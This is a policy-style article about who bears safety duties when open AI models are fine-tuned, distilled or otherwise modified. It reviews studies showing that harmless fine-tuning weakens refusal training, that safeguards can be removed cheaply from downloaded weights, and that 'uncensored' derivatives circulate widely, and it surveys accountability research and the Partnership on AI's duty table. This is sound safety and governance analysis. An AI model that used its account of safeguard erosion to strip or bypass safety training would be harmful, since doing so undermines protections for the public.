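# Dividing Safety Duties Between the Original Developers of AI Models and Those Who Modify Them

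## How modifying a model splits control over its safety

Several parties often work on an AI model in turn before anyone uses it. An original developer trains the model at great expense, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, tests it and releases it. A modifier then changes the released model, perhaps so that it answers medical questions better or runs on a laptop. The result is a derivative, which other modifiers may change again. These changes can remove some of the model's safety training or give it abilities that it lacked when the original developer tested it. Legislators, safety institutes and companies disagree about who must then foresee the danger, test for it, report it and pay for any harm.

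In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang list Meta (with its Llama 3 model) and Google (with Gemma 2) as original developers, and the makers of Meditron, a medical version of Llama, as modifiers. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) count anyone who alters another actor's model as a modifier, from an individual to a large corporation, but exclude those who use a model unchanged. They add that modifiers are useful because the companies that build the largest models are unlikely to have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt them to every hospital and law firm.

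### Kinds of modification

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. It changes the model's parameters, or "weights", the numbers (often billions) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some modifiers leave the parameters unchanged and instead train a small add-on called an adapter. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which gives it part of the larger model's skill. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models. Quantisation stores the parameters at lower numerical precision to reduce memory use, normally with the aim of keeping the model's behaviour the same. Adding tools connects the model to external software or equipment, such as a web browser or a laboratory instrument, and may take little or no further training.

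Most of what outsiders know about derivatives comes from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced which were derived from which. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's release, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants. The other 128 derivatives all descend from those two, so their starting point included any changes the two fine-tunes had made to IBM's safety training.

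By late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, both original and modified. The biggest family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the hub, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, and roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were being added each day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The figures differ partly because Hugging Face counts only models on its own hub.

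These totals overstate how many derivatives matter. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half the models on its hub have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Derivatives do get real use, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributed 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given more of the broad training that first built them, and 4% to quantised copies. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been modified at least twice.

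### How safeguards weaken

A derivative can become more dangerous because its safeguards weaken. Some modifiers remove the safeguards on purpose, which takes little money or skill if they have access to the weights. Others weaken them by accident, which is less obvious and harder to write rules for.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning can make a model less safe by accident. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid interface, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They trained each model for a single pass over popular datasets meant only to make models more helpful. Before and after training, they gave the model 330 harmful requests, thirty in each of eleven categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5 for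 harm. The table gives the share of replies that got a 5.

| Model | Harmless dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

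After the worst of these runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo still stayed below the top harmfulness grade on about two requests in three, but the rate of top-graded responses had risen nearly sixfold, even though the person modifying the model in this scenario wanted only a better assistant. Careless settings made the loss of safety larger. Mixing 500 examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, which is still far above its original rate. Using a thousand examples did no better than using 500.

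Further training on harmless tasks, such as writing recipes or summarising emails, can undo a model's refusal to help with fraud. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several partial explanations from researchers. Safety training seems to act mostly on the first few words of a reply, so anything that teaches the model to open helpfully can carry it past the point where it would have refused. The effects of safety training also seem to depend on a small fraction of the parameters, which later training can easily disturb. Some harmless datasets do more damage than others because of their content or their similarity to the safety data.

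The models in Qi's experiment are now old, but the effect persists in newer ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, treat it as established and think that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in models that take speech as input, with the success rate of harmful requests rising from single digits to as much as 87%. The 87% figure comes from fine-tuning on harmless recordings that the researchers had specially selected, so it is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary modifier should expect.

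Qi and colleagues found that more passes over the Alpaca data did not necessarily make the model more harmful. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found instead that longer training made safety steadily worse on every dataset, though less so on mathematics and code. The defences it compared delayed the decline but did not stop it. Differences in models and data may explain the disagreement. Either way, a modifier cannot assume that a short, innocent training run is safe or that a known defence will keep working through a long one.

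Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with the models they came from. Safety fell in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but rose consistently in UltraMedical. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves that adding safety data during fine-tuning limits the loss of safety. A careful modifier can therefore reduce the loss, provided that it knows about the problem and can measure it.

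The safety of a derivative model is hard to measure. Fraser and colleagues repeated safety tests while changing details of the fine-tuning that should have made no difference, but the scores varied widely. One passing score after one training run is therefore weak evidence that a derivative is safe. A standard refusal test may also miss some failures, such as the broad misbehaviour that training on one narrow task occasionally produces.

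### How capabilities grow

The other way to make a model more dangerous is to improve its capabilities without changing its refusals. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Points gained on a mathematics test and on a reading test are not comparable, so the paper converts each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

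If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores *p* on a benchmark, and the same model scores *p\** with the technique added, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*, where *C′* is the estimated computation needed to train a model to score *p\** without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the benchmark score as much as making the original training run five times larger would have.

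Most of the techniques scored above 5, and some scored above 20. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation to train. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the computation used in its original training. Across the techniques reviewed, fine-tuning typically took less than 1%, though one method that relied on a large set of scientific papers took about 10%.

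Some modifications save on training but make each answer more expensive to produce. In one experiment, a small model proposed a hundred answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model, fine-tuned as a checker, picked the best. The pair outperformed a model trained with 26 times as much computation, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. That expense would matter to a company with millions of customers, but hardly at all to someone who needs a single good answer to a dangerous question.

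The individual numbers deserve some caution. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments; they used other people's published results, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little for that particular benchmark. One of their estimates was 1.2 million, which they regard as implausible. The benchmarks also mostly tested ordinary skills, so extending the results to weapons or cyberattacks is an inference. The rough size of the effect and its low cost still hold, and those are enough to cause problems for a safety test that happens once, before release. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such a test gives only a lower bound on what a model may later be able to do, and that developers should leave a margin for later improvements.

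Later work supports this in general terms but does not measure it in the same unit. Hugging Face observed in its March 2026 report that fine-tuning for a particular task often quickly closes the gap between small models and the most advanced ones. It was referring to everyday work such as coding and document processing, and it has an interest in the claim because it hosts most of these models. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports experiments in which task accuracy kept rising and safety kept falling as training went on, so one modification can both add capability and weaken safety.

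Unlike the other techniques, distillation needs a teacher better than the student, so it can help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one but cannot push the strongest model further. Someone modifying an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may only want it to catch up. In one such case, a 13-billion-parameter model learned from the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at about 10.

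### Paid interfaces and downloaded weights

How much an original developer can do about any of this depends on how the modifier accesses the model. When a customer fine-tunes through a developer's paid interface, the customer uploads a dataset, the developer runs the training, and the customer gets access to the result while the weights stay on the developer's computers. In Qi's experiments, the only training setting OpenAI let the researchers choose was the number of passes over the data. With this arrangement, the developer can screen the dataset, add safety examples to it, test the new model and refuse to serve it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that inspects the training data and the resulting model and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Once the model is in use, the developer can still monitor how people use it and cut off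 their access.

These powers have limits. Screening requires reading customers' data, which may be confidential, and a filter for harmful material would find nothing in a dataset like Alpaca. Only testing the finished model would catch damage from training on such data.

The developer has none of these powers once a modifier has downloaded the weights. The modifier trains on its own or rented machines, often cheap ones, and need not tell anybody. The developer cannot see the dataset, insist on a test or withdraw the copy. It can attach a licence and publish advice, but Srikumar and colleagues doubt that licences achieve much, because they are hard to enforce. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes in breach of the original terms. Documentation also gets shorter, and about a third of the models on the hub have none. Some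 modifiers are open about what they have done. On Hugging Face's *Models* page in October 2026, several of the trending derivatives were labelled "uncensored" in their names, and two of these had more than 1.5 million downloads each.

The original developer has the money, specialist staff and test suites, and it knows how it trained the model. It can fine-tune its own model before release to see how dangerous others could make it. But it would have to guess which changes to try, and Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that any developer could predict or mitigate the risks of every possible change. Alibaba would have had to examine about 200 new derivatives of its Qwen models a day during the first seven months of 2026 just to keep up with those published on one hub.

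A modifier knows what it changed and why, but often knows little about the original safety training. It may be unable to test whether, for example, a model it turned into a medical chatbot has also become more useful to someone planning a biological attack. Many modifiers are small. Hugging Face reported that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. If the law puts the whole duty on the original developer, that developer must answer for changes it never sees, but shifting the duty to the modifier may require a hobbyist or a five-person firm to run tests it can neither afford nor design.

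## What studies of AI supply chains found about who feels responsible

Any rule about derivatives depends on the people who train, alter and ship models, and researchers have asked some of them what they think their own duties are. Later work often refers to *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022; revised 2023), which draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants came from eight companies, ranging from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff, and from three universities and six open-source projects. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants, and most interviews lasted about an hour.

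The engineers readily agreed that AI can do harm, but they mostly thought that preventing it was the job of someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

Participants assigned responsibility differently depending on where they worked in the supply chain. One university researcher had developed a general procedure for making machine-learning models more accurate. Asked whether any use of it would worry him, he could think only of ways people could abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Further down the chain, an engineer had assembled translation demos from existing open-source parts. He declined full responsibility for the parts because others had written them. He left any bias in the translations for the next engineer to handle, who he assumed would know about bias, and put final responsibility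 on the client who deployed the service.

A technical lead at a company that builds virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers talked to the users for him. He thought he should not be in those conversations at all.

### What "dislocated" means

The title plays on "located accountability", a phrase from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Widder and Nafus read her 2002 essay as starting from the idea that nobody sees a whole technology from above, so asking every engineer to foresee every outcome is futile. People see part of it from a particular position, where they have working relationships with suppliers, customers and users. Located accountability means answering for what one can see and do within those relationships. Accountability is dislocated when everyone acknowledges the harm but places the duty to deal with it elsewhere.

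Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building large software systems from self-contained parts. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s. Each part hides its inner workings behind a simple interface, so someone working on one part can ignore the others. They argue that engineers extend this habit from code to moral questions, which they leave to people working on other parts. One participant did no work on responsible AI because nobody had given him hours for it. A user-experience researcher thought he might fill in the company's ethics assessment better than an engineer could, since he talked to customers, but said it was not his role. Some teams had contractors write model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits.

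Growth made this worse. One participant knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them once his company's framework was released publicly and had 10,000 clients.

Many people in the same interviews did act on their concerns. One team removed parts of its toolkit that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a face recogniser, though it knew a determined user could still do so. Another team had a potential client who wanted software to track garment workers, and the sample videos showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept delaying the project until the client went away. People acted on problems outside their own module because they cared about their reputation, their users and what friends and family would say. So the disowning of responsibility that Widder and Nafus describe is a habit of the job, and people may drop it outside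 work.

They offer three remedies, which differ in how much modularity they accept. The mildest keeps the modules but improves their documentation. A model card would accompany the model from company to company, and each developer would add what it had learned about flaws and uses. This is easy to adopt, but it leaves the hard cases to journalists and regulators. Under a stronger remedy, customers would routinely question their suppliers about data and testing, and contracts would back up the answers. The most radical remedy is to give up on general-purpose parts and build software together with the people it will affect. Their example is a patient intake form that a researcher developed with community health workers in North Carolina over 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of fortnightly ones. The result may well be safer, but a company that releases a model for anyone to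 download has ruled out this way of working from the start, so only the first two remedies are practical for derivatives.

### From many hands to many companies

The worry behind these studies, known as the "problem of many hands", is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing had its own form of the problem, because groups and organisations write software, often using components that others have written. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit the barriers to accountability that she described and find that machine learning raises new difficulties for each.

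Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem of "many hands" has changed since Nissenbaum described it. The people she described mostly worked for one organisation, which sold a finished product. Now several organisations each run a component and pass data to one another, and the result depends on all of them. The paper is conceptual and reports no interviews. Its argument is based on how companies sell AI through the cloud.

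"Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains" treats accountability as an arrangement in which someone explains their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. This requires identifying the right person to answer for a problem, but typically nobody has overall control of a supply chain. Each company also has what the paper calls an accountability horizon: it knows its direct suppliers and customers but may know little about anyone a step or two further away. If a supplier's face-recognition service works badly on some groups of people, every application built on it inherits the fault, and the application's developer may find out only when something odd happens. The same would apply to the later generations of IBM's Granite family, whose makers started from someone else's fine-tuned model.

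Cobbe and colleagues also argue that these companies are unequal. A cloud provider with millions of customers hardly depends on any one of them, while each customer may depend on the provider for its whole business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can each appear several times in one chain, supplying a model at one point and the computers that run another company's model at the next. Cobbe and colleagues think such providers arrange their supply chains to keep control while limiting their legal exposure, for instance by extending them across borders to exploit differences between countries' laws. The strongest company in a chain can therefore benefit from saying that nobody is in control, even if that is true of the chain as a whole.

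They wrote mainly about models that stay on the provider's machines. Once anyone can download the weights, the original developer also sees less of the supply chain, because it may not know who is modifying the model. But a modifier no longer has to fear that its supplier will change or withdraw the model.

### A project that anyone can copy

Theories that base responsibility on control are hardest to apply to open release. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, studied an open-source project whose software makes deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. According to a 2019 study they cite, 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders publicly opposed that use. Eleven men from the project's community, including developers, moderators and users, agreed to interviews.

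The project's leaders felt they had very little control, which they blamed on the licence. The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and alter the code for any purpose, a right that the free-software movement calls "Freedom 0". The leaders had considered a filter against pornographic images and a watermark to mark the videos as fake. Many participants saw no point in either, because anyone could delete the safeguard and republish the code. One leader feared that adding a safeguard would make matters worse, because users would move to the unfiltered copy and to a community with no rules. Others said that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, or that the technology was coming anyway.

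This is partly a fair description of open release. The argument about copying applies almost unchanged to a downloadable language model, since a modifier can remove its refusals and upload the result. But the participants knew that removing a safeguard takes work. One thought a built-in restriction would stop a lot of people, because most of those who wanted pornography had no interest in how the software worked. Participants had come to treat "anyone can remove it" as meaning "everyone will", which needs separate evidence.

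The leaders used the control they had left by banning people who asked for help with pornographic videos and refusing to teach them. But one developer sometimes learned of such uses from crash reports and chose not to act, because the reports helped him improve the software.

Outside pressure influenced the project more than one might expect, given that the group thought itself powerless. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted its code, had put the page behind a login. One leader said that the public ethics statement was a response to these restrictions, and he adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required one before it would remove the login. GitHub could change how the project behaved, but it could not control what people did with copies they had already downloaded.

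Widder and colleagues chose this community because it was an extreme case and was unusually willing to talk about ethics. They caution against generalising to open source at large. Contributors to a project that encouraged the worst uses would presumably have answered differently or declined to be interviewed.

### What later work adds

Widder and Nafus posted their paper in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and few of the systems their participants described resemble a fine-tuned language model. Work from 2025 and 2026 is closer to that case, though most of it analyses supply chains without interviewing the people in them.

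In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) tested the engineers' assumption that a model can be treated as a separate part. They argue that fine-tuning blends the original model with the later training. It is therefore hard to tell from the finished model which behaviour came from the original and which from the later training, and this complicates any rule that makes each party answer for its own contribution.

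In one experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, under a constraint meant to keep the picture's background from affecting the answer. They then fine-tuned these models under various constraints, as a modifier might, and trained over 10,000 models in all. The modifier could undo the original developer's constraint, but the stronger that constraint was, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the modifier could reach. The original developer's choice affected that trade-off more than the modifier's did. But the experiment probably overstates how much the original developer's choices persist, because it retrained only the final layer of each network, which gives the modifier less freedom than retraining all the weights.

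Their other result concerns information. Suppose that a company uses software to screen job applicants and must explain a rejection, but another firm's model has already processed the CV. The company has to combine its own explanation with its supplier's, and any error in the supplier's explanation passes through. For a chain of *d* models, write *e*₁ for the expected squared error in the last company's explanation and *e_d* for that of the most distant supplier. Under some simplifying assumptions, Hopkins and colleagues prove that

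*e*₁ ≤ *C*^(*d*−1) · *e_d* + *K*(1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)),

where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy their explanations are. If *C* is 2, a chain of four models can multiply the first supplier's error by eight, before counting the errors that the others add. (If *C* is below 1, the first error shrinks along the way, so the alarming reading depends on the constant.) In simulations with small networks, explanations did get worse as chains grew longer. They also misled the people concerned, who would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision than an accurate explanation would have required.

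The theorem covers one mathematical kind of explanation, and nobody has shown that safety reports decay at the same rate. It still makes the idea of an accountability horizon somewhat more precise. A company can pass on everything it was told, in good faith, and still leave the next company poorly informed.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from an overlapping team, lists the parties to a supply chain, from cloud companies to users, and distinguishes four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it beforehand. The team works through a healthcare example under different market structures and argues that a party's market power shapes which responses are likely. The distinction is useful for derivatives because the same party need not handle all four responses. An original developer that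 releases its weights can do much to prevent harm before release and can pay compensation afterwards, but it cannot stop a derivative that is already running on someone else's computer.

*Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) is the closest thing to an interview study of modifiers. It covers people who publish generative models on open platforms, including some who fine-tune or distil other people's models. In interviews of 30 to 65 minutes, the researchers asked how developers document behaviour that emerges in a model and how they decide what to disclose when there is no stable standard for evaluating it. Those questions suggest a more charitable explanation for the thin documentation that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face. Fraser and colleagues saw safety scores vary widely between near-identical training runs, so conscientious modifiers may leave the safety section blank because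 they have no score they trust.

Few studies cover the whole supply chain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews five years of research and calls for studies that include original developers, vendors, modifiers and deployers together, with longer fieldwork and follow-up. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites Widder and Nafus's interviews to support the point that modularity can diffuse responsibility. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity and the supply-chain metaphor as one of four common barriers in the literature, alongside perceived neutrality, lack of power to act and organisational culture. These papers agree to some extent, but reviews that cite the same interviews do not add new evidence.

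An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that developers passed the main responsibility to users even when they said they were committed to preventing harm. But one respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. This fits Widder and Nafus's account, in which harm seems more pressing to people who work closer to those it might affect.

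### Does it follow that the law should step in?

Interviews with 27 people, or with 11, can show that a way of thinking exists and how its parts fit together, but not what share of engineers think that way. Widder and Nafus did not compare their participants with engineers who build whole systems alone, so they cannot separate the effect of modularity from that of ordinary commercial pressure, which they agree also matters. People's accounts of their work may also differ from what they do. The harms discussed were mostly bias, loss of privacy and misuse by customers. Neither study was designed to find out whether a modifier would feel responsible for making a model more useful to someone planning a biological attack.

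Even a perfect survey showing that engineers do not feel responsible would not establish that the law should make them responsible, because feelings are a poor guide to who could have prevented a harm. Engineers who do not feel responsible are sometimes right. The researcher with the general accuracy method, for example, may have had no practical way to prevent any particular misuse. Other participants felt uneasy but could do nothing about it, including one who could not say whether the US Army was using the software he had worked on.

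*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a better test: allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The business that uses the system would stay primarily responsible, but regulators would also recognise the part that developers and integrators play in creating the risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds that how a system is released can help determine who should deal with its harms. Feeling responsible is not a criterion in either test. Laws of this kind also usually bind companies, and a company can have a duty and a department to carry it out even if no individual engineer thinks about that duty.

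The interviews are more useful on whether a legal duty would change anything. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company, which had given them a shared vocabulary and a reason to raise the subject at work. But the effect was narrow. A researcher on military AI worried about measurable bias inside a weapon much more than about his customers' choice of targets. If a law requires a document, those model cards suggest that a contractor may end up writing it. A duty to test a derivative and act on the result would be harder to hand off.

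The law can also divide responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues point to European data protection law, where the EU's Court of Justice has held that several organisations can each be responsible for parts of the same processing. An organisation can be responsible even if it never had access to the data, provided that it influenced the processing, but it is not typically responsible for stages before or after those it influenced. By analogy, an original developer could be responsible for its decision to release a model without being responsible for everything done to the model later. Others are less concerned with working out who influenced what. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for strict or enterprise liability, under which a victim need not prove which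 person was careless.

Defenders of modularity can fairly reply that dividing the work lets specialists do each part better. Hopkins and colleagues say that outsourcing lowers costs, and they see the growth of AI supply chains as a sign of a healthy industry. Williams and colleagues credit modifiers with sector knowledge, which also supports this argument. Specialisation can help with safety too. The virtual-reality company met most of its customers in person and could turn some away, which nobody further up the chain could do.

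Studies of modular design in ordinary software have had mixed results. Widder and Nafus cite some in which modular programs needed fewer repairs and were easier to fix, and others in which too many small modules caused trouble, which some researchers blame on errors where the modules meet. The second group is more worrying for fine-tuned models. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a specialist who checked only the original model or only the harmless dataset would have passed it. The failure appeared only in the combined model, so somebody has to test that model, and good work on the separate parts does not settle who should do it.

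## The Partnership on AI's table of duties along the value chain

The Partnership on AI has drawn up a table to try to settle who should do what. It is a non-profit made up of companies, universities, campaign groups and media organisations, and its *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) puts the number of partners at more than 100. When it published its first guidance on releasing AI models, the Partnership on AI (2023) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff had helped, and its board included people from Meta, IBM and Intel. The large original developers therefore had a say in the scheme, but it does not bind them.

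### From one kind of actor to four

That guidance appeared in October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 voluntary guidelines for companies, such as testing a model before release, documenting it for the people who will build on it and monitoring it afterwards. The demands grow with a model's capability and with how widely its developer releases it. All 22 guidelines concern the original developer, which the Partnership calls the "model provider". The list of other actors runs from hardware suppliers to users but does not include those who modify models.

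The Partnership's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024) reports that people who commented on the draft pointed out that once a model is widely available and easy to adapt, its original developer is not the only one responsible for using it safely. On 11 April 2024 the Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop for 50 experts from industry, universities and civil society. They discussed how to reduce harm from open models without making them less accessible, and which actor is best placed to carry out each safeguard.

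Srikumar and colleagues described the results in a July 2024 report on the value chain for open models. That November, the Partnership put their list of measures, almost word for word, into a revised version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for open models.

### Fifteen measures

The report maps everyone from cloud companies to users but assigns duties to only four groups: original developers, "model adapters", hosting services such as Hugging Face, and application developers, who build models into products. The term "model adapters" is slightly broader than "modifiers" as used elsewhere on this subject, because it includes companies such as Databricks that help others modify models.

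The table below follows the report's appendix. Its first ten measures are meant to prevent harm, the next two to detect it, and the last three to respond to it.

| Measure | Original developer | Modifier | Hosting service | Application developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and filter training data responsibly | Primary | Secondary | – | – |
| Run internal and external safety and misuse evaluations | Primary | Secondary | – | Secondary |
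| Disclose that content is AI-generated | Primary | – | – | Primary |
| Give guidance and tools to those who build on the model | Primary | Secondary | – | – |
| Publish a responsible-use licence | Primary | – | – | – |
| Moderate hosted models | – | – | Primary | – |
| Add safety measures for the specific use | – | Primary | – | Primary |
| Release in stages | Primary | – | – | – |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Primary | Secondary | – | – |
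| Mark models with signatures or "fingerprints" | Primary | – | – | – |
| Monitor misuse, unintended use and feedback | Primary | Secondary | Secondary | Primary |
| Set up channels for reporting incidents | Primary | Secondary | Primary | Primary |
| Enforce consequences for policy violations | – | – | Primary | Primary |
| Plan for withdrawing models and responding to incidents | Primary | Secondary | Primary | – |
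| Develop and follow transparency reporting standards | Primary | – | Primary | Primary |

Original developers have a primary role in twelve of the fifteen measures. Modifiers have a primary role in one, a secondary role in seven and no role in the other seven.

It is unclear how much a secondary actor is expected to do. According to the appendix, a secondary actor "should consider, adapt, or support" the measure. The report's summary table marks primary actors with a dot and uses a question mark for "merits exploration". The number of question marks in each row matches the number of secondary actors in the appendix, except that the row for guidance and tools has one extra, probably for hosting services. So a secondary role seems to be a mild duty in the appendix but an open question in the table. Even the primary roles are loosely worded. For instance, original developers "should" filter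 their training data but only "can" run safety evaluations.

The modifier has one primary role, adding safety measures for the specific use, and shares it with application developers. Srikumar and colleagues include filters suited to the application, further training on human feedback, and continuing tests that the adapted model stays safe and unbiased for its intended use. The original developer has the primary role in other safety testing. The developer can try to break its own safeguards before release, and it can fine-tune the model to behave as badly as possible and observe the results.

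Someone who turns a general model into a medical chatbot therefore has a clear duty to check its medical answers. Whether they should also check if the chatbot has become more useful for planning a biological attack is, at most, worth exploring. This is partly reasonable, since few modifiers could run such a test. But the original developer tests its model before the derivative exists, so nobody is clearly responsible for testing the derivative for dangers outside its intended use.

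One sentence in the appendix partly fills this gap. It counts modifiers as a kind of model provider and suggests that they, too, can let outside researchers test their models.

Modifiers also have only a secondary role in keeping a model's safeguards working. Srikumar and colleagues write that modifiers "could seek to preserve or augment" what the original developer built in. That looks too weak, since one of the easier precautions for an ordinary modifier is to mix refusals into the training data, which helped in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

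### Intimate images, actor by actor

The report's own worked example is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people that others make or share without their consent. Srikumar and colleagues give each actor something to do about it:

- The original developer obtains its training data responsibly and screens it for harmful content.
- The original developer and the modifier both add filters that stop the model from producing such images.
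- The hosting service enforces its content rules against models that someone has tailored to make them.
- The application developer adds software to detect the images and a way for users to report them.
- Social media platforms, which have no column in the table, limit the spread of any images that get through.

The appendix gives more detail on screening for child sexual abuse material. An original developer can compare its training images with databases of known abuse images and report any matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. It should also keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in its training data, to reduce the risk of building a model that can generate abuse images.

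Some of these steps work much better than others when the modifier is the one who wants the images. Such a modifier will not add a filter and can remove the original developer's, as the leaders of the open-source deepfake project knew. Screening the training data should be harder to undo, because the modifier then has to find suitable images and fine-tune the model on them. Much of the remaining burden falls on hosting services, applications and social media platforms, which may have had no part in making the model. Someone who modifies a model at home and sends the pictures privately avoids all three.

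Srikumar and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the steps need not happen in order and that each actor's options depend on the incident. They take the example to show that open models need safeguards at many points, since no single company can enforce them all. The example also shows how much depends on whether the modifier is willing to help.

### Careless modifiers and malicious ones

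The report deals with willingness by distinguishing misuse from reckless use. Misuse is deliberate wrongdoing, such as removing a model's safeguards. Reckless use comes from "misguided or uninformed actions". Lawyers usually call people reckless only if they knowingly took a risk, so the word is harsh for someone who fine-tunes a model on Alpaca without knowing that this can weaken its refusals.

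Uninformed and malicious modifiers need different remedies. Better documentation and free tools such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that helps developers filter risky outputs, can help an uninformed modifier, but a malicious one will ignore them. Srikumar and colleagues want product-safety rules to address reckless use as well as misuse. They add that misuse may call for defences outside the AI industry, such as security procedures in biology laboratories and teaching people to recognise AI-generated disinformation.

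The report does not carry the distinction between carelessness and malice over into its fifteen measures. All eight measures that give modifiers a role depend on the modifier's cooperation, so they can reduce carelessness but will do little about malice. The main technical answer to malice would be a safeguard that survives modification. The report mentions research into "self-destructing" models, which would stop working if someone tried to remove their safeguards, but describes this work as fairly early-stage.

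### A chain that is not a line

Srikumar and colleagues also warn against picturing the value chain as a straight line, because fine-tuning may happen once, several times or never, and some companies have more than one role. They suggest that rules may need to consider the point at which someone acts as well as the kind of work they do.

The table is hard to apply to these cases. A firm that fine-tunes a model and builds its own application has six primary roles, because it is also an application developer. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model but builds no application has one primary role, even if far more people use the hobbyist's model.

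Models built on already modified models raise a similar problem. Most of IBM's Granite family descends from two fine-tunes, and whoever made those was in effect the original developer for everyone who built on them. The table still gives them only a secondary role in providing guidance, even though the makers of the later models would have needed it from them.

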